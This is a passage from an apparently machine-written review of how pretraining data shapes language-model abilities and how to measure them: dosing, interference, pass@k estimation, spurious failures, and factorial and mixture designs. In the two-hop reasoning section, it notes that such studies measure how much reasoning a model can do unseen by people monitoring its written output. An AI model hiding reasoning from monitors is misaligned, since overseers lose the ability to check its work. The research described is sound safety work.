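The gains in the last two rows, which are out-of-distribution, are small but statistically significant, with about 8,000 test problems at each length. Bordt and Pawelczyk print an 11-step problem that the model solved without an unnecessary step, to argue that it wasn't using a shortcut. One example proves that the model can do this, but not that most of its correct answers came from sound reasoning. A program that checks every step, like the one Zhang and colleagues wrote, could show whether they did.

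I would also be wrong to read the low scores at 11 and 12 steps as a limit on length.

The model had already fallen to 9.1% on 10-step problems, the longest in its training data, so it had barely learned them.

Model size mattered too. The 546-million-parameter version did better than the larger twin that had never trained on the problems, while the 179-million-parameter version did poorly even on one-step problems. Bordt and Pawelczyk suggest that it was too small to learn the task in their setup. This explanation doesn't extend to every setup, because Zhang and colleagues' model, with only 100 million parameters, learned similar problems when it trained on nothing else.

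### Interference between experiments

Ten experiments in one run are as good as ten separate runs only if they don't affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whichever of the others are in the run. Checking this directly would mean training a model for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of experiments.

As a substitute, they took a partly trained OLMo 2 model and trained it for another 100 steps with about 1% of the data replaced by material from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment, and once with all the material together. To confirm that the method could detect interference, they tried it on ten standard benchmarks, which they expected to overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on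 the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant effects between their own experiments.

This is reassuring about large, direct effects, but the test could miss others:

- It lasted 100 steps, whereas the real run lasted 100,000, so an effect that builds up slowly might not appear.
- It used one outcome per experiment. For reasoning, this was accuracy on one-step problems, so interference that affected only the 11-step problems would go unnoticed.
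- It can't test the removal of text. The partly trained model had already read the passages that the recitation experiment removed, and leaving them out for 100 steps would change almost nothing.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, including Bordt, 2026) discusses the more general problem and names interference as the main difficulty for single-run designs. It also warns that continuing to train an existing model, which takes less compute than training from scratch, may measure the wrong effect. In privacy research, for instance, fine-tuning on the same text several times makes models look more prone to leaking it than ordinary pretraining does. The interference test relies on continued training of this kind.

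Wei and colleagues used a more direct and more expensive check. The training data for their main models included three groups of inserted text, relating to copyright, privacy and leaked test questions. They trained three more models from scratch, each with only one group added, and compared them with a model that had all three.

### Frequency, position, then the right answer

Adding too little material can leave a model with a habit that looks like partial knowledge. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They trained small GPT-2-style models on two passes through a billion tokens of mostly ordinary text, with 0% to 1% of it replaced by sentences that correctly compared two countries. The full paper gives the models' size as 163 million parameters, while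 the conference abstract gives 124 million.

A model can answer such a question in at least three ways. It can pick the country that appeared more often in its training text, which would be France. It can always pick the first country in the prompt or always the last. Or it can compare the areas and pick Brazil. To find out which it was doing, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicted its choices from frequency, position and true area, and left out each factor in turn. If leaving out frequency made the predictions much worse, for example, the AI model was relying on frequency at that point in training.

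At every dose, the models first chose by frequency, most strongly around step 200. With 0% or 0.01% of comparison sentences, they then chose by position until training ended at step 7,560. With 0.1%, they chose by position for a shorter time and began to compare areas around step 2,500. With 1%, they never went through a period of choosing by position and were comparing areas within 1,000 steps. A model trained at the 1% dose also learned to compare pairs of countries that the researchers had held out, so memorized pairs don't explain the result.

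Chan and colleagues conclude that the ability needs a critical density of examples. Their results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the model on the 0.01% mixture needed more training. It was trained on only about 200,000 tokens of comparisons in its entire run, while the model on the 0.1% mixture had been trained on about 650,000 by step 2,500. Training the 0.01% model more than three times as long would help to distinguish the two explanations.

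An ability can therefore seem absent because training stopped too early. At the 0.1% dose, a researcher who stopped at step 2,000 would have found no sign of it. The same can happen in large models trained on natural text alone. Chan and colleagues tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 2, which are copies saved during training. The 32-billion-parameter version compared countries correctly 60.1% of the time after 202 billion tokens, 73.1% after 403 billion and 82.0% after 697 billion. Guessing would give 50%. A run as long as Bordt and Pawelczyk's would have ended before the improvement.

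Stopping training early can also make a model seem to have an ability it lacks. The 1-billion-parameter version scored 66.7% after 5 billion tokens and 44.3% after 693 billion, and never learned the task. Its early score was high because larger countries tend to be mentioned more, so choosing the more frequently mentioned country is often correct. Questions that ask for the smaller item reveal this shortcut because the more frequently mentioned item is usually the wrong answer. On eight of nine such tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model was choosing mainly by frequency at its first checkpoint.

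Chan and colleagues also evened out how often each country appeared in the training text. The frequency phase became weaker and the models learned the comparison sooner. But they had to select different documents to do this, which also changed the subject matter, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the result.

### What code and reasoning data do to other abilities

Developers often add much larger amounts of material, especially computer code, in the hope of improving reasoning in general. In the best-known early test, *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the tokens.

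Reasoning in ordinary language was best at 25% code, where the average score was 3.4% higher than without code. (These are relative changes, so a score of 50 would become 51.7.) Reasoning scores stayed above the text-only model's up to 75% code, but the model trained on code alone scored 18.3% lower than the text-only model. World knowledge scores dropped by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75%. Programming scores rose steadily with the share of code.

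The quality of the code mattered as well. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of a code-only model's training data with verified, machine-written Python problems, the model's reasoning score rose by 9%, a larger gain than from adding code to text. Perhaps the problems and their worked solutions helped more than code as such.

Later work supports this suspicion. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that pure code did not directly improve reasoning in controlled pretraining with a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. It suggests that some of the earlier gains came from documents that mix code with explanations and mathematics. Averaging different tests into one "common sense" score can also hide opposite effects. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Among 1-billion-parameter models, those trained on more code tended to score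 lower on two tests of everyday physical reasoning (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) but somewhat higher on a test of social reasoning (0.51).

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, added worked mathematical solutions directly. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens, mixing mathematical web text with a collection of solved problems. They then measured how badly each model predicted the solutions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, so lower numbers are better:

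| Share of solved problems | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

The benefit was greatest when the collection made up 10% to 20% of the training data, and it nearly vanished at 50%. But the collection had only 277 million tokens, so a larger share also meant more repetition. At 100%, the model trained on the whole collection about 36 times. Its error on the training text fell to 0.2 while its error on GSM8K kept rising, which is a sign of memorization. The best share might therefore be different for a larger collection.

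Huang and colleagues also analyzed why a mixture should beat either ingredient. In their simplified task, some examples teach single facts, and others show how to chain several facts together. Every fact appears by itself, but a fraction q never appears in a chain. For chains of L steps, they proved that in a simplified linear model the best weight on single facts is approximately

β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L(1 − q)

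If 30% of the facts are missing from the chains, the best weight for training on plain facts is about 0.54 for two-step chains and 0.60 for four-step chains. Longer reasoning therefore calls for somewhat more of this training, contrary to what one might expect. Small transformers showed broadly the same trend, though several mixtures often did about equally well.

### Choosing the dose, timing and baseline

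A designer should record a dose both as a count and as a share, because either can matter. Wei and colleagues inserted the same 79.9 million tokens into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger corpus memorized the inserted text less well. It is better to test several doses than one, since the response can be abrupt, as with the 1% threshold that Zhang and colleagues found for exposure before reinforcement learning. Some tasks may show no response. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied only a 30% slice of the data and found that 14 of 27 tasks responded detectably to training on their own examples.

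To measure the effect of repetition separately, Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each inserted text to appear between 0 and 256 times. The texts that never appeared served as a control group within the same model.

Wei and colleagues found that models can forget text they read early and never see again, and Aryabumi and colleagues found that code in the final stage of pretraining improved reasoning. Both findings seem to favor adding material late, but Huang and colleagues got their best results by mixing in solved problems from the start. When the problems made up 20% of all training tokens, the error was 1.744 with an immediate start and 2.411 when they came only in the last fifth of training. The immediate start spread the problems over the whole run, including its end, while the late start trained the model on nothing else during the last fifth. The comparison therefore doesn't separate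 the effect of timing from that of concentration, and it includes no model that received the problems early and then stopped receiving them.

Finally, added material replaces other training text. The loss hardly matters when the addition is 0.09% of the data, but a model trained on 25% code has lost a quarter of its ordinary text, which could by itself explain a small drop in knowledge. A third model trained with neutral replacement text, like the one in Renduchintala and Bhatia's grammar experiment, can separate the effect of the added material from the effect of the lost text. This control is also useful at small doses. For the reasoning experiment, the neutral text could be the same word problems without their solutions. If that model also scored well above 39.2% on one-step problems, part of the gain came from familiarity with the wording.

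## Measuring an ability without false successes or false failures

A model that only guesses gets about 4% of Bordt and Pawelczyk's word problems right on a single attempt, but given 64 attempts at each problem, it gets 94% right at least once. A researcher who looked only at the 94% figure could wrongly conclude that the model can solve the problems. Researchers can just as easily miss an ability that a model has.

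### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to sample k answers and see whether at least one of them is correct. For a single problem this gives only a yes or a no, which may change on the next try. Researchers therefore sample a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate how often a random choice of k from those n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

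C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the formula to HumanEval, the programming test that talkie's developers used.

Suppose that 2 of 64 answers are correct and k is 8. A random choice of 8 answers leaves out 56. The first correct answer is among those 56 with probability 56/64, and if it is, the second is also among them with probability 55/63. The choice therefore leaves out both correct answers with probability 0.76, so pass@8 is about 0.24. Treating 2/64 as the model's true success rate would give 0.22, and that shortcut is too low on average. The pass@k estimate gets noisy when n is close to k, so *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends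 sampling at least two to four times as many answers as k.

For a test with many problems, researchers should apply the formula to each problem and then average the results, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does. Pooling answers from different problems can be badly misleading. If a model always solves one problem and never solves another, its average pass@8 is 50%, but pooling 64 answers to each problem would give 99.7%.

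When all 64 answers are wrong, the formula gives zero for every k, even though the model's true success rate may be above zero. A model with success rate p gives 64 wrong answers in a row with probability (1 − p)⁶⁴, which is 5% when p is 4.6%. At 95% confidence, 64 failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 4.6%. (The standard two-sided interval would allow rates up to 5.6%.) Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 samples without a success.

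In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings, but never in combination, and then tested them on 150 problems that required both. None of the models solved a single problem in 64 attempts. After all three received the same reinforcement learning, two stayed at zero, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, scored about 48% on a single attempt.

Qu later found in Gemma's training logs that, before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If the test problems were equally hard, there was about a 64% chance that the model would solve none of a set of 150, given 64 attempts at each. Zero was therefore the most likely test result even for a model that could sometimes succeed. When successes are concentrated in a few problems, adding problems to the test helps detect them more than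 adding attempts does.

### Right answers by guessing

A model that guesses at random among ten possible answers has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.9⁶⁴) of being right at least once in 64 attempts. A high pass@64 on such a test is therefore not evidence of ability.

One remedy is to use questions with many possible answers. Each of Qu's problems has 100,000, so 64 random guesses would include the right one less than 0.1% of the time. The other is to check the steps as well as the answer. Qu's program checks the string after every operation, and Zhang and colleagues' program checks every quantity in a word problem. When no program can check the steps, Qu recommends reading a random sample of the successful solutions and reporting how many reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

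Researchers can't check a model's steps when they are testing whether it can reason without writing any. They have to design the questions to rule out guesses and memorized answers, which can introduce false failures.

### Invented facts that models could not combine

Suppose a model has learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To say where Russ's spouse was born, it has to use both facts in sequence. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Hay, who links the facts, the bridge. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, studied whether models can answer such questions without first writing down the bridge. They wanted to know how much reasoning a model can do that people monitoring its written output would not see.

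Earlier tests with real facts were hard to interpret. A model that names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have identified John Lennon and then recalled his wife, or it may simply have been trained on many texts that mention Ono and the song together.

Balesni and colleagues therefore invented 693 triplets, each with a person, a spouse and the spouse's birth city. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on questions and answers about them, with 30 wordings of each. For 450 triplets, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without the intermediate step. The researchers hoped these examples would teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the single facts and used the two-hop questions as the test.

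All four models recalled the single facts, and they did well on the test questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. The researchers also measured how much probability Llama and Qwen assigned to the correct city, and it was about the same as for cities taken at random from other test answers. This is stronger evidence than the low accuracy, because models that had partly combined the facts would have given the correct city somewhat more probability, even if they rarely chose it.

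The researchers then tried to remove two possible obstacles. A transformer processes text through a fixed sequence of layers, so it can look up Hay's birthplace only in layers after the one where it identified Hay. To put the facts in the right order, the researchers trained the first fact of each pair into the lower layers of Llama and the second into higher ones. In another experiment, they trained Llama to represent the bridge internally while it processed the question. It learned this for the training questions but not for new ones. Neither change brought accuracy above chance.

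At this point, someone could easily have concluded that language models can't combine two facts without writing. But the models succeeded under three other conditions:

- When the two facts appeared in the same training document, Llama answered some of the two-hop questions correctly.
- It also did so without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with ten other triplets.
- When one fact was invented and the other was real, Llama answered about 20% of the questions. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional woman, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had Scala as her favorite programming language, then asked about the creator or release year of her favorite language.

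The third result is the most convincing. A model trained on documents that mention both Russ and Showing can learn to associate the two directly, without using Hay, and Balesni and colleagues suggest this may explain the first success. But no document had connected the fictional woman with the facts about Scala, so Llama had to combine what it had learned about each. The 20% also understates how well Llama combined facts, because it knew more than 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones, and it could hardly combine facts it didn't know.

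### Spurious successes and spurious failures

Balesni and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish two errors. In a spurious success, a model gets the answer from memory or a shortcut, and researchers credit it with reasoning it didn't do. In a spurious failure, an artificial setup keeps a model from using an ability it has. Their first experiment, which they had carefully designed to avoid the first error, could have led to the second.

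The precautions against these errors can conflict. Testing a model on invented facts rules out memorized answers, but the model learns those facts in a short period of fine-tuning, whereas it learns real facts from many kinds of text over a long pretraining run. Testing on real facts avoids that difference but makes memorized answers hard to rule out.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used only real facts and removed every question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text. They still found that models could combine facts, but the results depended heavily on the bridge, the intermediate answer that connects the facts. The best models scored 80% when the bridge was a country and only 5% when it was a year, as in "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in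 the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" A test that used only years would have missed most of the ability.

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that a real second fact made such a difference, and they left the reason open. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained small transformers from scratch on abstract symbols and found that the models could combine two facts only if the second had already served as a second step in other training examples. Facts about Scala may well have served as second steps in pretraining, while Hay's birthplace appeared only as a fact on its own. If this is the reason, models should fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one, which Balesni and colleagues did not test.

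The failure in the small transformers also depended on their design. When the researchers sent the network's output through the same layers a second time, the network did much better on the combinations it had failed on before.

Newer models combine real facts much more often. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported in January 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro, without written reasoning, answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, can answer some questions that need four or five hops. The models had learned these facts in pretraining, so the results don't contradict the failure with invented facts. But they show that language models don't always have to write down the intermediate answer.

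In *ImplicitHop* (October 2026), Detkov, Karish and colleagues reported results for 15 open models with reasoning switched off. They built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and tested a model on a chain only if it knew every fact in it. They also dropped chains with a likely shortcut, such as a direct link in Wikidata between two entities that weren't neighbors in the chain. From memory, three leading models (versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) correctly answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop chains and at most 12% of chains with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts using invented names, mixed in with 16 decoy chains, all three correctly answered every two-hop chain and at least 94% of three-hop chains.

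The same three models did much worse on another task that also put all the information in the prompt. They were given a list of the connections among 50 to 60 points with two-letter names and had to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. They were right 9% to 40% of the time, and a random guess would be right about one time in seven. Both tasks need two hops, but they are not equally hard, because each fact in a Wikidata chain leads to a single next entity, whereas a point can have several connections.

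The experiment gives good evidence that the 15 models tested use facts in the prompt more reliably than remembered ones. Detkov and colleagues call their results a fundamental limitation of current models, but that seems too strong, because the scores depend so much on the form of the task and all 15 models were open.

### What to try before reporting an absence

After a failed test, researchers can look for a spurious failure in four steps, starting with the cheapest.

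The first is to test each primitive alone. One of Qu's two operations moves the first digit of a string to the end. The other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. If a model can't do one of them, its failure on the combined problem isn't evidence that it can't combine them. Qu scores a model by its weakest primitive because a single unreliable operation can make the whole solution wrong.

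If the model passes all these tests, a missing primitive is an unlikely explanation, but small error rates on individual steps can still lower the combined score. A model that performs each step correctly 90% of the time will complete four steps without an error only 66% of the time, and ten steps 35% of the time, even if it has no special difficulty combining them. Researchers should therefore compare the combined score with the score expected from the model's single-step accuracy.

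A test of a primitive operation can produce a false failure. Qu trained another version of each model on the first operation alone and then on 300 problems that combined it with the second. These models scored 0% or 1% on the second operation by itself, yet they solved between 2% and 9% of the combined problems at least once in 64 attempts. They had learned to use the second operation within a longer solution, but not when a prompt asked for it alone.

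The next step is to vary the prompt's wording, answer format and worked examples, as well as the randomness in sampling. Allen-Zhu did this after the large models, both with and without Canon layers, barely beat guessing on the two-hop question about birth years. Other wordings, answer formats and kinds of fact made no real difference, so poor phrasing probably did not cause the failure.

When a model acts in several steps, its score also depends on the software around it. The company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, from noze, quotes results from ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI-3 test. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the test with one adapter (the software that connects the model to the test) and 99% with another. The post cautions that such a score measures the complete system. A better adapter can remove an obstacle, but it could also do part of the task for the model, which would turn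 a false failure into a false success.

Researchers who vary the prompt can never rule out that an untried one would have worked. If they try fifty prompts and report the best score, that score may also be inflated, since some prompts will do well by luck. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of problems and measuring the ability on another.

If the model still fails, researchers can supply part of the solution. Qu proposes a handoff curve, which gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures how often it completes the rest. If H(t) is that success rate, then

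composition gap = H(t) − H(0)

A large gap suggests that the model can carry out the later steps but has trouble reaching them on its own. In a two-hop question, supplying the bridge leaves only one fact to recall. A related check is to let the model write out its own steps. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, this showed that the models could retrieve the facts and use them in sequence, and had difficulty only when they had to do so without writing.

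The gap needs a baseline too, because supplying steps always leaves fewer chances for error. A model that gets each of four independent steps right 90% of the time has an H(0) of 66% and an H(2) of 81%, and this 15-point gap comes entirely from having fewer steps left to do. The supplied steps may also reveal the method, so success after a handoff doesn't prove that the model could have found it on its own.

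The last step is to fine-tune the model on a small number of examples and test it on new problems. When Qu gave 300 mixed examples to the three models that knew both operations separately, their success rates on a single attempt rose from zero to 19%, 75% and 96%. Such a quick gain suggests that the models already had much of what they needed and that no deep obstacle was stopping them.

Quick improvement from examples doesn't prove that the models had the whole ability beforehand, because the examples may have taught them to combine the operations. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models also caught up quickly, although they had seen none of the removed proteins in pretraining. A twin model pretrained without the relevant material can help separate the two explanations. If it improves just as much from the same examples, the examples probably taught the ability.

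Light fine-tuning can also fail, as Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered more than 90% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of two-hop questions such as "When was Y's closest friend born?" The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about some of the people, using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. Accuracy for the other people stayed at about 1% with every LoRA setting they tried. The models may have lacked the ability, since the same design reached 76% for people whose facts had appeared in combination during pretraining. But the researchers didn't try reinforcement learning, which in Gemma's case succeeded after every test attempt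 had failed.

If all four steps fail, researchers can report that the ability is absent, provided they also state the test conditions. For example, they could accurately have reported that Gemma, before reinforcement learning, solved none of 150 problems in 64 attempts each with a particular prompt and sampling method, although it could perform both operations separately. They would have been wrong to report that it couldn't learn to combine the operations from its own attempts, because it had learned to do so after 150 training updates.

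## Finding which combinations of training content produce an ability

Comparing two training sets that differ in one type of content works well when that type has an effect by itself. But some abilities may need two types together, and researchers who add them one at a time could conclude that neither helps. Testing every combination would avoid this mistake, but the number of training runs doubles with each additional type. Ten types would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs.

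### Designs that need fewer runs

Statisticians worked on this problem long before language models existed, mainly for farming and industry. With one of their designs, the 12-run Plackett–Burman design, researchers can screen up to 11 training data ingredients by training only 12 models. Each ingredient is included for six of the models, and any two ingredients appear together in three. To estimate an ingredient's effect, researchers subtract the average score of the six models trained without it from the average score of the six trained with it.

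A screening design works poorly when ingredients matter mainly in combination. Suppose that A and B do nothing separately but raise the score by 12 points when both are present, and that the other eight ingredients have no effect. Three of the six models with A also have B, so A appears to add 6 points, and so does B. The estimates would be the same if A and B each added 6 points independently. The pair also distorts the estimates for the other ingredients. The three models with both A and B can't be split evenly between those with and without another ingredient, C, so C appears to add or subtract 2 points although it does nothing. The design can pick out a few strong ingredients, but it confounds their effects with the effects of pairs, which a search for combinations is meant to find.

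To measure pair effects properly, researchers can fit an equation of this form:

score = baseline + effect of each ingredient present + extra effect of each pair present

Ten ingredients form 45 pairs, so the equation has 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 unknowns, and estimating them takes at least 56 runs. Including the effects of three ingredients acting together would add another 120 unknowns. Bordt and Pawelczyk's method of putting ten experiments into one run doesn't help, because it works only if the experiments don't affect one another.

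Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, applied this approach to five changes in a small language model's design and training algorithm. The statistics are the same as for changes to training data. Of the 32 possible combinations, Sengupta trained the 16 with one, three or all five changes, which is just enough to estimate a baseline, five single effects and ten pair effects.

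The drawback is that the effect of each pair of changes can't be separated from the effect of the other three acting together. If "on" counts as +1 and "off" as −1, the five values multiply to +1 in every combination that Sengupta trained, so the product of any two values always equals the product of the other three. Repeating the runs reduces noise but doesn't remove this ambiguity, so researchers have to assume that effects of three changes at once are small.

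One of the five changes, a gate in the attention layers, shows that testing one change at a time can be misleading. The gate reduced the model's prediction error by 0.019 when Sengupta added it to the basic model, but averaged over the 16 combinations, it made almost no difference, increasing the error by 0.002. Some other change presumably made it redundant, though the design can't show which one. The other four changes helped on average, and their benefits mostly added up. The interactions were small and appeared again when Sengupta repeated every run with a different random seed.

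The repetition was important because 16 runs with 16 unknown numbers leave no data for estimating the noise. Sengupta first used a standard workaround that assumes most effects are close to zero, but it overestimated the noise about sixfold and hid the benefit of one useful change. A researcher who used exactly 56 runs to test ten ingredients would face the same problem.

Training data has a further complication, because its ingredients are usually shares of a fixed total. More code means less of something else. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, therefore borrowed a method from the design of recipes and chemical blends, which have the same constraint:

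predicted error = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the share of source i, and βᵢ is the predicted error of a model trained on that source alone. βᵢⱼ measures how far the predicted error for a blend of sources i and j departs from the weighted average of βᵢ and βⱼ. A negative value means the blend has a lower predicted error than that average. For the 17 sources in the study, including web pages, patents and legal opinions, the equation has 17 + 136 = 153 terms.

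Mao and Du fitted it to 512 tiny models from RegMix, an earlier project, using a technique that sets weak terms to zero. Several sources that looked poor alone became useful in combination, especially with web text. In a simulation, they could remove about a quarter of the runs and still recover the ranking of mixtures, if they chose the remaining mixtures by calculation rather than at random.

A pair term can be negative even when neither source makes the other more useful. The first few percent of any source usually help more than later additions, so a blend can beat the weighted average even if the two sources are unrelated. Mao and Du also predicted a model's error on text, which can fall without any particular ability appearing.

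### Ranking data with small models

Researchers can also save money by training a small model on each candidate dataset, then training the large model on only the best dataset. This works only if the datasets rank the same for large models as for small ones.

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, used 1,050 models to test whether the training corpus that produces the better small model also produces the better large one. The models covered 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The researchers compared every pair of corpora by the models' average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Comparing models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus for 1-billion-parameter models in about 80% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. Because the number of training tokens was proportional to model size, each 150-million-parameter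 model took only about 2% as much computation as a 1-billion-parameter model.

An accuracy of 80% means about 60 wrong decisions among the 300 possible pairs. Some of these errors are due to noise, since runs on the same corpus could differ by a couple of points. Others occur because the ranking changes with size, with one corpus better for small models and another for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict these changes by fitting trends across several model sizes, but none of their eight methods led to better decisions for the same amount of computation.

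The reliability also depended on the test. Tiny models were informative for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but almost no model smaller than the final one was informative for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On programming tests, small models fail nearly every problem whatever their training data, so their scores can't be used to rank the data. When the researchers instead measured how much probability a model gave to the correct program, their decisions went from little better than guessing to about 80% accurate. The same change didn't help with two mathematics tests.

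*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such comparisons have a more basic flaw. Researchers usually train all the small models with identical settings, but different datasets work best with different settings. The most important setting is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. In one comparison, a web dataset gave better results than a version of itself with more duplicates removed at one learning rate, but worse results at a slightly higher one. Developers tune a large model's settings to its data, so small-model comparisons should aim to predict which dataset would do best after tuning.

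Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets using small models and compared that ranking with the one from larger models tuned separately for each dataset. At the usual learning rates, the correlation between the rankings was below 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they trained the small models with much lower learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92.

This improvement takes little extra compute and is useful for choosing a general corpus, but it is less suitable for finding what produces a particular ability. A model trained at a very low learning rate learns little in the same number of steps, so an ability that appears only after long training, such as comparing countries by size, might never appear. Both studies also ranked whole corpora, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often the effect of a particular combination of ingredients carries over to a larger model.

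### Data that teaches learning from examples

Language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. An early controlled experiment found that it depended on two properties of the training data at once.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a transformer on sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence had eight characters with numerical labels, followed by a ninth that the model had to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed by memorizing labels. But some sequences were "bursty", meaning the ninth character had appeared three times among the first eight. In those sequences, the model could also find the label among the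 earlier examples.

The test used two characters that were absent from training and randomly labeled them 0 and 1, so the model could do better than 50% only by using the labeled examples in the sequence. Performance improved as the share of bursty sequences increased and as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. In-context learning emerged only when the data had both properties. Ordinary text has both, since most words are rare and a rare word that appears once in a document is likely to appear again.

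Models that learned well from the prompt tended to be worse at remembering the labels from training. They could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly in the proportions of words in a natural language, though even then they didn't memorize the rarest ones. Older recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same data, did not learn from the prompt at all. The experiment shows that one data property can be useless without another, but it used images and labels, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

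Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how much variety a model needs. Each of their tasks was a hidden list of eight numbers, w, that turned an input x into an output:

y = w · x + noise

A prompt contained up to 16 pairs of x and y from a single task, and the model had to predict the next y. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in the training data. They then compared the model with two ideal methods for estimating w:

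- The first assumes that w must be one of the training tasks. It takes an average of those tasks, weighted by how well each one fits the examples: ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of task i given the examples.
- The second, ridge regression, works for any w: ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy. Here X contains the inputs, y the outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix.

The first method is the best possible for the training tasks but does badly on new ones. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like this method. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression, so it did slightly worse than the best possible on the training tasks but much better on new ones.

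The effect of training on more examples of each task reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With fewer tasks, the extra examples made the model stick more closely to the tasks it had seen, but with more tasks, they made it better at new ones. Increasing only the amount of data could therefore harm or help generalization, depending on how varied the data already was. The threshold is specific to this setup, since it was about 2,900 tasks for a smaller model and also changed with the size of the problem and with weight decay, a setting that keeps the parameters small.

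### More combinations or more examples of each

The same question arises when a task combines familiar parts. With a limited number of examples, researchers can cover many combinations thinly or a few combinations densely:

number of examples = possible combinations × coverage × density

Coverage is the share of combinations that appear in training, and density is the number of examples of each combination that appears. If the total number of examples stays fixed, doubling the coverage halves the density.

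In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this tradeoff in diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. They trained small models from scratch on simple drawings generated by a program that set the size, position, rotation, number, color and shape of the objects. The main experiment used four shapes and eight colors, which gave 32 combinations. The training data included every shape and color but left out some combinations, and the researchers tested whether the models could generate those.

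The researchers used training sets of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 images. Raising coverage improved accuracy at each size, even though it left fewer images per combination. Adding images without adding combinations had no consistent benefit. With 10,000 images and 75% coverage, each training combination had only about 417 images, and the models drew all eight missing combinations correctly.

Another set of experiments suggests that coverage matters less than the number of partners each part has. Sethi and colleagues varied the number of shapes, the number of colors and the coverage, using about 15,000 images in every case. When each shape appeared with two colors on average, accuracy on unseen combinations was about 40%. With four colors it was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%. Coverage of 25% means two colors per shape if there are eight colors but four if there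 are 16, so the same coverage can give quite different results.

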